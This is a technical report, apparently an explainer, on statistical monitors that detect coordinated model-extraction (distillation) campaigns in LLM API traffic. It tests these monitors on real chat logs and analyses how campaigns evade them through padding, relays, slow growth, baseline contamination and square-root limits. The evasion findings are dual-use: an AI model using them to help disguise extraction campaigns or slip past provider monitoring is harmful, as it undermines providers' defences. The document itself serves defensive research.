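For the summary, it uses 300 random waves that run through the embedding space in different directions. Each query falls at some point in a wave's cycle, which we can draw as an arrow of length 1 pointing in a particular direction. For each wave, the monitor adds up the arrows from all of an account's queries:

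ρₐ(ω) = Σ exp(−i ω·φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the embedding of query *x*, and ω sets the wave's direction and length. If an account sends 33 similar queries, the arrows point roughly the same way and their sum has a length close to 33. If the queries are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel out and their sum typically has a length of about √33, or 5.7. Long waves respond to broad topics, and short ones to near-copies and templates.

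The monitor then compares each account with the previous four weeks of traffic:

yₐ = V^(−1/2) (ρₐ − nₐμ) / √nₐ

In this formula, nₐ is the account's number of queries, μ is the average contribution of one ordinary query, and V describes how those contributions vary. For example, if 10% of last month's queries were about mathematics, we would expect an account with 33 queries to send 3.3 on that topic, with a standard deviation of 1.7. An account that sends 12 is about five standard deviations above the expected number. Updating the comparison every week allows for gradual changes in what people ask about.

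Next, the monitor compares every pair of accounts. It multiplies their deviations wave by wave and adds up the products, so two accounts score highly if they differ from ordinary traffic in the same way. This produces a table with a row and a column for each account:

C = YYᵀ / r

Each row of Y contains one account's deviations, and *r* is the number of deviations per account.

To find a group in this table, the monitor gives each account a weight, choosing the weights that make the weighted total of the table as large as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. These weights form the top eigenvector, and the total is the top eigenvalue. If the accounts were independent, the eigenvalues would fall within a predictable range. A large enough coordinated group produces an eigenvalue above that range, and most of the weight falls on the group's members. The monitor's candidate group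 is the smallest set of accounts that together carry half the weight.

### Why hollowing helps

The table's diagonal compares each account with itself. An account with very unusual interests has a large diagonal entry, which can give it most of the weight even if it has nothing in common with any other account.

Take three colluding accounts, A, B and C, that ask somewhat more about mathematics than usual, and a student, D, who asks almost entirely about chemistry. A, B and C each have a deviation of 2 in mathematics and 0 in chemistry, while D has 0 in mathematics and 5 in chemistry. Leaving out the division by *r*, the table is:

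| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Dividing the weight equally among A, B and C gives a total of 12. Putting all of it on D gives 25, so the monitor selects the student.

Khilar's solution, called hollowing, is to scale every account's deviations to the same overall length and then set the diagonal to zero:

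| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now A, B and C give a total of 2 and D gives 0, so the monitor selects the campaign. How far each account deviates no longer matters, only whether several accounts deviate in the same direction. The full formula is

R = Δ^(−1/2) (ỸỸᵀ − Δ) Δ^(−1/2)

where Ỹ is Y after subtracting the average of all accounts, and Δ contains the diagonal of ỸỸᵀ. Subtracting the average removes changes that affect everyone in the same week. The example leaves this out because a single unusual account has too much influence on an average of four.

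In the example, A, B and C each carry a third of the weight, so any two carry more than half and the monitor would name only two. In Khilar's early tests, which used the table without hollowing, the monitor also named only part of the group. When it raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named were colluding, but these made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An investigator would have reliable starting points but would still have to find the rest.

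### Scoring the group

The monitor will always find some candidate group, so it also needs a score that shows whether the group is unusual enough to investigate. Khilar compares how concentrated the group's pooled queries are on a broad topic with how concentrated they are at close range, where near-copies and templates count most:

T = ln S(broad) − ln S(close)

S is 1 for independent queries and rises as they become more concentrated. If a group of honest users pastes the same template, both values might be 20, and T would be 0. If a campaign sends many different mathematics problems, the values might be 60 and 2, and T would be 3.4. Because T compares two measurements of the same group, changes that affect both equally cancel out.

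Khilar runs the same calculation on whole past weeks and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. One version uses the previous eight weeks and another uses all earlier weeks. In a test with 250 ordinary accounts taken from different weeks, the median score was 1.27 and the 99th percentile was 3.28. To exceed that threshold, a group's broad concentration must be more than about 27 times its close-range concentration.

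Shuffling queries or accounts to create artificial "ordinary" weeks would be easier, but it would set the threshold too low. Shuffling breaks up classes with the same homework and teams with the same script, so the monitor would raise false alarms about such groups in real traffic. Thresholds also go out of date. When Khilar set one from early weeks and never updated it, it caused false alarms in 12% of later tests instead of the intended 1%.

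### The benign-coordination barrier

Benign coordination, caused by such things as homework deadlines and company scripts, limits what the monitor can detect. To be noticed, a campaign must score higher than every group of ordinary users in the same week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier, and defines it for a false-alarm rate α as

B = the smallest τ for which P(highest benign group score ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

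Suppose a provider records the highest score of any benign group each week for 200 weeks, and only two of those scores are above 3.3. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the barrier is about 3.3. The provider would detect a campaign that scores 3.5 but miss one that scores 3.0.

Khilar acknowledges that this nearly restates what a threshold is. The definition is still useful because the barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can estimate it without having seen a campaign. The same campaign could therefore be visible on one service and invisible on another.

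Khilar simulated accounts querying an image classifier. Without groups of honest users, tests of query concentration detected every campaign among 100 accounts. They detected none once about one tight cluster of ten honest accounts was present at a time. Queries from the honest clusters were 83 to 159 times as concentrated as independent queries, compared with 26 to 30 times for queries from the campaigns.

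Real traffic can also become more coordinated over time. For each week of real traffic, Khilar divided the top eigenvalue of the hollowed table by its value after shuffling queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean users were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the first set of test weeks and 2.22 in a later set from the same chat service.

### Results on real conversations

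The ordinary users in the main tests came from *WildChat* (2024), which offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. Khilar used the English messages and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. The first release contained about a million English messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks. Khilar used the last 24 weeks to develop and compare detectors.

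Repeatedly adjusting a monitor after seeing its results on the same weeks of data makes those results look better than they would on new data. Khilar therefore fixed the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that were not used in development.

To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of a week's ordinary accounts with colluding accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, with volumes matched to those of ordinary users. An alarm counted as a detection only if the monitor raised none in a comparison window without the campaign.

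Results from the development weeks depended a lot on the campaign's subject. Khilar compared the monitor without hollowing with a per-account test and with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the batch test that Liu and colleagues used.

| Source of the campaign's prompts | Khilar's monitor | MMD | Per-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems (MetaMathQA) | 93% | 60% | at most 1% |
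| Generated programming tasks (Magicoder) | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects (Alpaca) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms, no campaign | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The per-account test caught almost nothing because no colluding account was unusual on its own. The monitor caught most of the mathematics campaigns but almost none of those that covered many subjects. A broad campaign does not concentrate on any topic that ordinary users rarely ask about. An operator who wants a student model with general skills may therefore escape detection without trying to hide.

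MMD's false-alarm rate of 11.6% is much higher than the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues reported for randomly split datasets. Khilar compared each week's traffic with that of earlier weeks, as a provider would have to, so changes in traffic over time may explain some of the difference. Khilar's somewhat different settings may also have contributed.

Part of the monitor's advantage over MMD comes from its more stable threshold. When Khilar used the test weeks themselves to set both methods' thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor caught 80% of mathematics campaigns and MMD caught 58%.

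On the 17 untouched weeks, Khilar tested three ways of choosing the group. The first used the original table, the second used the hollowed table, and the third examined up to 20 candidate groups from the hollowed table and kept the highest score. The campaign again consisted of generated mathematics problems.

| How the monitor chose the group | Campaigns caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original table, one group | 86% | 1.8% |
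| Hollowed table, one group | 100% | 1.9% |
| Hollowed table, up to 20 groups | 97% | 1.9% |

With a different embedding model, these detection rates were 86%, 100% and 100%, and false-alarm rates were at most 1.3%. The two models are closely related, so this is only a limited check. Campaigns that mix in ordinary queries, grow slowly or relay real users' requests are harder to catch.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because the test windows overlapped, as they did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The hollowed version raised no false alarms in 960 windows during development. That would suggest a rate below 0.3% if the windows were independent, but they came from only 24 weeks. A monitor that raised false alarms in 12% of weeks would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 24 weeks.

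False alarms also accumulate when a provider runs the test every week. In the untouched data, a quarter of the simulated runs without a campaign produced an alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar tried a stricter method that adds up evidence across weeks and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The evidence has to reach ln(100), about 4.6, and one week can add at most about 2.24, so even an obvious campaign takes three weeks to detect. By then, a campaign of this size would have sent about 4,900 queries. Khilar did not try this method with the version that takes a single group from the hollowed table.

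These are consumer chats, not API traffic, which contains more automated work. The scrambled IP addresses are also a poor substitute for accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, describes them as far less reliable than logins and cookies for identifying individuals. The study removed 3,099 addresses from a later WildChat release because they probably belonged to shared networks. They accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. VPNs, by contrast, split one person's messages among several addresses, which could make some honest users in Khilar's data look like coordinated accounts.

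Khilar also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries in a week, or fewer than five in some tests. The accounts OpenAI observed in July sent an average of four matching prompts over two days. The monitor would have excluded those that sent nothing else that week.

All of this comes from one independent researcher, and no other group has reported results with the monitor on a provider's own logs. Khilar released the code and a list of 184 predictions written before the experiments, 74 of which failed. This makes the work easier to check than most, although nobody outside the project recorded when the predictions were made.

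### The monitor detects a change of topic

Khilar designed the score in the belief that questions in an extraction dataset would be concentrated on a topic but contain few near-copies, because the dataset's creators remove duplicates. The experiments did not support this explanation. Adding four rephrased versions of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80%. The score detected campaigns using human-written questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in 94% of weeks, compared with 79% for campaigns using generated problems.

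The monitor therefore responds to a group of accounts that concentrates on a subject ordinary users rarely ask about, whatever the reason. Honest customers do this when they evaluate a model. Khilar simulated teams that ran the GSM8K test from 3 or 10 accounts, and the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as for an extraction campaign. Teams that ran MMLU, a test covering many subjects, triggered it in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

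Hollowing helps only when the honest team is small. On the untouched weeks, the hollowed version flagged the GSM8K test every week when ten accounts shared it, but in 34% of weeks when three did. It responds to the number of accounts that move together, so a large evaluation team looks much like an extraction campaign.

Researchers who study social media face the same difficulty. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish state-backed campaigns on Twitter from other communities, including members of the US Congress and academic security researchers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of campaign activity that the classifier finds, was 0.98 on new activity from campaigns it had already seen. The score was only 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns,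 mainly because the classifier flagged more legitimate activity. Politicians and academics also share messages and promote the same events, so coordination alone does not reveal a group's purpose.

For some campaigns, no improvement to the monitor would solve this problem. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, independently of the other traffic, a group of honest accounts sends queries that are statistically identical to a campaign's. Khilar shows that any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α can detect the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If honest teams run the same mathematics test in half of all weeks and the provider accepts 1% false alarms, it can detect a matching campaign in at most 2% of weeks. To do better, the provider needs information that distinguishes the campaign from the honest teams, such as payment data or an explanation from the customer.

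The measured false-alarm rate of about 2% may therefore understate the rate at an API business, where customers routinely evaluate models. New evaluations would cause false alarms. If evaluations were already present in the past weeks used to set the threshold, they would raise it and make similar campaigns harder to detect.

### Small campaigns in large populations

The main tests used small populations. The 50 colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the development tests, but they would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population, Khilar found no detector that both kept its false-alarm rate close to the target and caught a useful proportion of campaigns.

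To see what goes wrong, Khilar kept the campaign at 1,640 queries from 50 accounts and added ordinary accounts from different weeks. The detection rates in the table are optimistic because Khilar set the thresholds using the test data, which a provider could not do.

| Accounts in the population | Colluding share | Original table, one group | Hollowed table, one group | Hollowed table, up to 20 groups |
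|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The campaign remained distinctive at every population size, because its 50 accounts scored above the threshold whenever Khilar gave them directly to the scoring step. The monitor failed because it selected other accounts. Larger populations contain more groups of ordinary users with something in common, and some of these groups had larger eigenvalues than the campaign. From 2,500 accounts upward, the campaign ranked between second and fourth in the hollowed table, so a monitor that checked only the top group missed it.

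Examining up to 20 groups solved that problem but made it harder to set a usable threshold, because each additional group is another chance for ordinary users to produce a high score. With thresholds based only on past data, the best version had a false-alarm rate of 5% in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, where it caught between 53% and 100% of campaigns. Real populations may be harder still, because Khilar combined accounts from different weeks, which removed much of the coordination that occurs when people respond to the same event or deadline.

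Dividing a large service's accounts into small groups does not help either, because it separates the colluding accounts. When Khilar split a population so that each group contained only one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests. A provider would need other evidence, such as a shared payment card or hosting company, to group the colluding accounts together.

The campaigns reported in 2026 used far more than 50 accounts, which would increase their share of the population. If a service had 100,000 active accounts, the 3,500 in Alibaba's campaign would be 3.5%, slightly above the range in which every detector failed. If it had a million, they would be 0.35%. Providers have not published how many active API accounts they have, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality.

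## How well can a campaign hide among ordinary users, and what does hiding cost it?

A campaign is hardest to detect when its accounts send the same kinds of queries as ordinary users, in the same proportions. If some honest group regularly behaves exactly like the campaign, no test of the queries can reliably find it. If a small difference remains, a provider can find the campaign eventually, but it may need months of evidence. To match ordinary use more closely, most attackers have to send queries that are of little use for training the student model. A company that relays its own customers' requests may avoid most of these extra queries.

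### When honest users behave exactly like a campaign

Khilar's limit on the chance of detecting a campaign that matches an honest group, α/π, follows from counting. Suppose a provider watches 1,000 weeks without a campaign and accepts false alarms in ten of them, so α is 1%. In 200 of those weeks, an honest group sends queries that are statistically identical to a campaign's, so π is 20%. Even if all ten false alarms fall in those 200 weeks, the test flags only 5% of them. A week with the real campaign looks like one of the 200, so the test has at most a 5% chance of flagging it.

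The limit on the detection rate loosens as matching groups become rarer. If one is present every week, the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate. If one appears in only 1% of weeks, α/π is 1, so the limit allows any detection rate.

The argument covers every possible test of the queries, but it holds only if the two groups match in everything the test uses, which may include the queries' subjects, their order and how they are divided among accounts. The limit does not apply to other evidence, such as how accounts react when the provider slows some of them at random.

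### Why relays come closest to a perfect match

A relay forwards queries from real people, so its operator doesn't have to imitate ordinary users. A campaign without customers soon runs out of prompts that are both useful for training and typical of ordinary users, while a relay receives new ones all day. In the large reseller network that Anthropic described in February, customers presumably paid for the requests that hid the distillation traffic.

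For the α/π limit to apply, the relay's accounts must resemble ordinary accounts as well as send real prompts. An account that carries many people's requests may jump between unrelated subjects more often than one person would. Khilar's tests hint at this. When the simulated colluding accounts sent random prompts from real users, the hollowed version of Khilar's monitor scored those weeks above ordinary ones 88% of the time, probably because the accounts were less focused than a real user's. No week scored high enough to raise an alarm. Many honest API customers also send requests from thousands of people through one account, so mixed subjects would be weaker evidence on an API than in consumer chat.

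A relay may also forward only some of its customers' requests, as DeepSeek did with users of coding tools. The relay's traffic would then contain a larger share of programming requests than the provider's overall traffic, but no larger than an honest software company's.

A relay that wants reasoning traces may also be detectable from the extra requests it sends to get them. Anthropic found that Moonshot sent Claude further requests to recover the reasoning behind answers it had relayed. Ordinary customers have little reason to send such requests, so a provider could look for them even if the relayed questions look ordinary.

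Nobody has simulated a relay to find out whether any of these differences is large enough to detect. Khilar calls this the most important experiment left open. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, where they tested detectors on two kinds of extraction queries. One set came from a fixed pool in which 80% of the prompts were real chat messages. The MMD test flagged none of its 20 batches, and SEAT flagged one. The other set consisted mostly of questions generated from templates and follow-ups to the answers, and both detectors flagged all 20 batches. Each batch held only 50 queries, which is very few for MMD, and there were only four benign test batches, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. Still, the results suggest that natural prompts are much harder to detect than generated ones, even when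 every query in a batch belongs to the campaign.

### A small difference delays detection

If a campaign's traffic differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the evidence against it grows every week. A provider can add up weekly log-likelihood ratios, much as it adds up clues that link two accounts. The average amount of evidence that a campaign week contributes is the relative entropy

D = Σ P₁ ln(P₁/P₀)

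where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of each possible weekly result with and without the campaign. The best possible test with a false-alarm probability of α needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average.

Suppose a monitor raises false alarms in 1% of ordinary weeks, and the provider acts only when it has enough evidence to keep the overall chance of a false accusation at 1%. It then needs ln(100), or about 4.6, units of evidence. The table shows how long that takes:

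| Weeks flagged while a campaign runs | Evidence per week (D) | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 0.43 | 11 weeks |
| 10% | 0.14 | 32 weeks |
| 1% | 0 | never |

Halving the weekly detection rate from 20% to 10% triples the time the provider needs to identify the campaign, but a campaign that must run for a year to be useful may still fail. The calculation assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign doesn't change, and that the provider knows what ordinary weeks look like.

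In Khilar's experiments with the original table and the stricter rule that adds up evidence across weeks, the median time to detection in the development data rose from three weeks to 15 when half of each account's queries were natural prompts. In the later, untouched data, most such campaigns went undetected for all 16 weeks of the simulation. A difference in the traffic therefore helps detection only if it changes the monitor's score.

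### The square-root law

To find out how many useful queries an attacker can add before an ideal monitor would notice, Khilar first worked out which campaign would be hardest to detect. That campaign takes all its queries from what real users ask and changes only the proportions, so that useful subjects appear more often. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries fell in the region of mathematics that Khilar treated as useful.

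If *p* is the useful share in ordinary traffic and *c* is the share in the campaign, each query contributes this much evidence on average:

d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)]

When *c* is close to *p*, this is approximately (c − p)²/[2p(1 − p)]. Over *n* queries, the campaign sends m = n(c − p) more useful queries than ordinary users would, and the total evidence is about m²/[2p(1 − p)n]. Keeping the total below ln(1/α) gives

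m ≤ √[2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)]

Khilar's simulated campaigns sent 1,640 queries a week, or 19,680 in twelve weeks. The same number of queries from ordinary users would include about 291 useful questions (0.0148 × 19,680). Under the formula with α = 1%, a campaign could include about 51 more.

To stay hidden, a campaign has to keep its extra useful queries within the random variation of ordinary use. The number of useful queries in 19,680 ordinary ones has a standard deviation of about 17, so an excess of 51 is three standard deviations. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of queries, so sending four times as many raises the expected number of useful ones to about 1,165 but only doubles the excess the campaign can hide, to about 103.

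An attacker who kept to the limit would therefore get about 342 useful answers from 19,680 queries, or one for every 57 queries. The ratio is much better for an attacker who targets a popular skill. If 30% of ordinary queries were about programming, the attacker could send about 5,900 programming questions at the normal rate and another 195 within the limit.

These figures are for a monitor that knows which accounts to watch, knows the exact distribution of benign queries and uses every difference between that distribution and the watched accounts' queries. The calculation also treats queries as independent of each other, which isn't true within a conversation. Khilar calculated a second, far looser limit for a monitor that recognises accounts devoted to mathematics but doesn't know which of them collude. In a population of 100,000 accounts, about 250 would belong to honest mathematics users,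 and about 14 colluding accounts could hide among them for twelve weeks. At 33 queries a week each, they would send over 5,500 queries, many of them presumably useful.

Real detectors fall much further short of the ideal. Khilar built a campaign in which half the queries were real mathematics prompts and half were other real prompts. With *c* = 0.5, the formula gives 1.42 units of evidence per query, so an ideal monitor would need only three or four queries. The campaign sent 1,640 a week, about 500 times as many. Yet on the untouched weeks, none of the three versions of Khilar's monitor caught it more than 4% of the time. The square-root law is a poor guide to how much a real campaign can hide today, because real monitors have to find the accounts first and measure only some of the differences.

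The hollowed version still scored weeks with this campaign above ordinary weeks 97% of the time, but rarely by enough to cross the threshold. Adding up scores over several weeks might therefore catch the campaign. However, the 88% figure for accounts filled with random prompts suggests that part of the signal came from how Khilar assembled the accounts.

The law comes from research on hidden messages, where it also depends on the assumptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that in some models the amount a sender can hide grows in proportion to *n* instead of its square root. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that this can happen when the sender can write the innocent-looking text as well as the message. A relay has a similar advantage, because the useful questions are already part of its customers' traffic. If a fifth of those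 customers' requests are useful for training, a fifth of the relay's queries will be useful no matter how many it sends.

### Padding with ordinary queries

Padding means mixing ordinary queries into a campaign so that it stands out less. Khilar tested it on the untouched weeks by making half of each colluding account's queries natural prompts, without changing the total. The table also includes a simpler method that counts the queries under each topic.

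| Detector | No padding | Half padding | Half real mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table, one group | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollowed table, one group | 100% | 57% | 4% |
| Hollowed table, up to 20 groups | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Topic counts | 61% | 37% | 10% |

The hollowed version with one group caught 50% to 57% of padded campaigns across three random draws of the campaign. It caught 89% with a second embedding model and 96% when Khilar tested each week's whole population of 260 to 469 accounts. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 2% in all these tests. Topic counts also caught some padded campaigns, but their false-alarm rate rose to 11% when tested on the whole populations.

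In the earlier example of three colluding accounts and a chemistry student, padding half the queries cuts the colluding accounts' entries in the original table from 4 to about 1, while the student's entry stays at 25 and so stands out even more. In the hollowed table, which ignores the size of each deviation, the three colluding accounts still match each other perfectly. In real traffic, padding also adds some random variation, so detection still falls.

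Checking up to 20 groups worked worse because it requires a higher threshold. The padded campaign was still in the top group, but its score was below that threshold. Khilar recommends running both hollowed versions, since the one that checks several groups works better in large populations.

Padding still works in those larger populations. With 10,000 accounts, the version with up to 20 groups caught only 17% of padded campaigns, even with thresholds chosen from the test data. When Khilar based the thresholds on past data, in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, it caught 3% to 10%. The 50% to 96% result therefore applies to small groups of accounts in which the campaign makes up a large share.

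An attacker can also influence which accounts a monitor flags. In one test, Khilar concentrated a campaign's most distinctive queries in five of its 50 accounts. The version using the original table flagged only those five, so banning only the flagged accounts would have left most of the campaign running. The hollowed versions still flagged 49% to 59% of the other 45 accounts.

### When the campaign is already in the reference data

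A monitor learns what is normal from past traffic, so if a campaign was already running then, some of its queries become part of the baseline, even if the attacker didn't intend this. If a provider built its first monitor in August 2026 from the previous three months of traffic, the baseline could have included an undiscovered campaign as large as Alibaba's.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on MMD by adding extraction queries to the benign reference pool and recalculating the threshold. The table shows how often the test then flagged clean windows and windows that contained a campaign:

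| Campaign share of the reference | Clean windows | Windows with a 5% campaign share | Windows with a 10% campaign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for mixed windows. If the campaign's share of queries is *r* in the reference and ρ in the window, the average positions of the reference and the window differ by (ρ − r)(μ_a − μ_b), so the squared signal is proportional to (ρ − r)² and disappears when the shares are equal. If 10% of the reference is campaign queries, a window with 10% campaign queries looks normal, and a window with none looks as unusual as a 10% campaign would against a clean reference.

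Heavy contamination causes many false alarms, which should lead the provider to check its reference. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because it doesn't change the false-alarm rate, but it still cuts detection at a 5% share by almost half.

Khilar simulated a campaign that grew slowly during the eight weeks before the test. Once the campaign reached full size, the hollowed version with one group caught it 32% of the time, compared with 98% when the same campaign began suddenly. Detection fell from 89% to zero for the version with up to 20 groups, and from 80% to 2% for the original table with a threshold based on all earlier weeks. A long history gives little protection because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the campaign's own scores start to determine it once the campaign affects more than 1% of past windows. By starting slowly, the attacker gives up some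 of the answers it could have collected in those eight weeks.

Khilar proposes keeping fixed copies of the reference and of the data used to set thresholds, running them beside the regularly updated ones, and investigating when thresholds drift. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted data, controlling what enters the reference, repeatedly checking the monitor on recent benign traffic, and using estimates that a few bad samples can't shift much. A fixed reference becomes outdated as customers' interests change. In Khilar's development data, using a fixed reference raised detection of slowly growing campaigns from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate was 5.2%. A score that compared fixed and updated references caught only 3% of these campaigns. Liu and colleagues did not test their safeguards, and neither they nor Khilar have shown how to solve the problem.

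### What the student model loses

To measure the price of hiding, Khilar turned each campaign into the questions and answers it would have collected and trained small models on them. The main student had 360 million parameters and could initially solve only 3.5% of problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. These are its gains after 3,000 queries:

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain |
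|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| The same, half padding | 7.6 | 73% |
| Mathematics problems rewritten to resemble users' messages | 4.4 | 42% |
| Half real mathematics prompts, half other real prompts | 2.2 | 21% |

Khilar counts the last two campaigns as evading every detector, but neither kept more than 42% of the full gain. Neither had enough prompts that were both useful and natural-looking. A language model rewrote 5,000 problems, but only 395 passed a classifier trained to distinguish them from real messages. After Khilar adjusted the selection to match real messages more closely, the rewritten campaign contained the equivalent of only 151 different problems. That campaign ran only on the development weeks.

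The student learned no mathematics from the natural prompts used as padding, so it gained about as much from a padded campaign as from an unpadded one with half as many queries. An attacker with enough money and time could make up for this by sending twice as many.

Quick detection does not undo what the student has already learned. The monitor caught one campaign of generated problems in its first week, but by then the campaign had sent 1,640 queries and the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 queries. In the padded campaigns that took 15 weeks to detect under the stricter rule, the student had gained 15.5 points by the time of detection.

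When the student already had the skill, hiding didn't measurably reduce its gains. A model with 500 million parameters, which started at 34.4%, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and the same from 100 queries that were half padding. More queries didn't help, probably because the examples mainly taught it how to present its answers. Such a campaign could also be very small, with 50 accounts sending two queries each.

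Liu and colleagues measured the effect of hiding differently, by choosing queries that reduced the MMD signal. They copied a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Detection at a 5% campaign share fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, while the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. At a campaign share of 10% or more, the test still caught every window, so the attacker lost a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in the risk of detection.

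### Would hiding be as expensive for a large company?

Khilar's 42% is a rough figure because it comes from one small student, one mathematics test and two training runs. The hidden campaigns raised the student's score by 4 to 18 of the 400 test problems, and an accuracy of 8% on 400 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs, so Khilar did not test what a student would learn from a current model. The model that rewrote the problems had only 1.5 billion parameters. A much stronger model could probably write more convincing messages, which would ease the shortage of prompts that held back the hidden campaigns.

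The accused companies also train far more capable models, which already have many of the skills in such tests. The benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a student with 8 billion parameters. When trained directly on the teacher's answers, the student averaged 60.7% accuracy on six tests after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. If extra queries don't improve the student, an attacker can replace some of them with padding without reducing its accuracy. But these were mostly multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A company trying to copy long programming sessions may be closer to the case of Khilar's weaker student, and the scale of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba suggests Alibaba expected large collections to be worthwhile.

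In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can considerably improve a model's programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the reported campaigns collected, although it published no figures. An attacker might therefore send fewer queries to avoid detection and still get much of the benefit. Khilar also tested only mathematics, so the ordinary prompts added as cover counted as waste, but a company that wants a better general-purpose model could get some benefit from training on those answers.

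## What does monitoring cost the provider and its customers?

The main burdens of monitoring are reviewers' time and the harm to honest customers, whose text the provider has to store and whose accounts it sometimes restricts by mistake. Computing is a small part of the burden.

### Computing and storage

A service that receives a billion queries a day might convert each one into an embedding. Khilar used MiniLM, a small, freely available model that produces embeddings of 384 numbers. It processes at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, and about 10.6 million of its parameters are used in most of the calculation. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a full-length query takes about 5.4 billion operations.

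Khilar ran the monitor on an Nvidia T4, a modest GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) that can perform up to 65 trillion operations per second. If it reaches a fifth of that speed, embedding a billion queries takes 116 hours of GPU time, so five T4s could handle a billion queries a day. At an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour each, they would cost about $60 a day.

That covers only the first 200 words or so of each query, and a request from a coding agent may contain tens of thousands of tokens. If queries averaged 10,000 tokens and the provider embedded all of the text in pieces of 256 tokens, it would need about 190 GPUs, costing $2,300 a day in total. Buying the embeddings from another company would cost $200,000 a day at $0.02 per million tokens, the price at which OpenAI launched its small embedding model in 2024. That is still only 2% of what customers would pay to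 send the same text at $1 per million tokens. Customers' programs usually resend the earlier part of a conversation with each request, so the provider can avoid much of the work by embedding only the new part.

A 384-number embedding takes 1,536 bytes at four bytes per number, which comes to about 1.5 TB a day. The table compares this with other records a provider might keep, before compression:

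| Record kept for each query | Size | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHash fingerprint | 8 bytes | 8 GB | 240 GB |
| Embedding, one byte per number | 384 bytes | 384 GB | 11.5 TB |
| MinHash fingerprint, 100 values of four bytes | 400 bytes | 400 GB | 12 TB |
| Embedding, four bytes per number | 1,536 bytes | 1.5 TB | 46 TB |
| Text of 10,000 tokens | about 40 kB | 40 TB | 1,200 TB |

Storing 30 days of full-size embeddings would cost about $900 a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, and storing the text would cost $24,000. Searching the embeddings quickly is more expensive, because a nearest-neighbour index works best in a server's memory. The 46 TB of embeddings would fill 46 servers with 1 TB of memory each, or 12 servers if the provider stored each number in one byte.

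The statistical tests add little computation. Khilar's weekly group test took about 0.2 seconds for a few hundred accounts and 0.5 seconds for 1,000. The monitor can find the same groups of accounts whether it compares the accounts in pairs or compares the deviations with one another. With 600 deviations per account, a table comparing deviations has 360,000 entries no matter how many accounts there are, while a table comparing 100,000 accounts in pairs would have 10 billion. The remaining work grows in proportion to the number of queries, and calculating the 300 random waves takes roughly 0.01% as many operations as embedding the text.

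### How many flagged accounts are guilty?

Suppose 50 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to an extraction campaign, and the provider tests every account with a detector that has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 45 of the 50 campaign accounts and about 1,000 of the 99,950 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign.

In general, if a share π of accounts are colluding, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the guilty share of flagged accounts is

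πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

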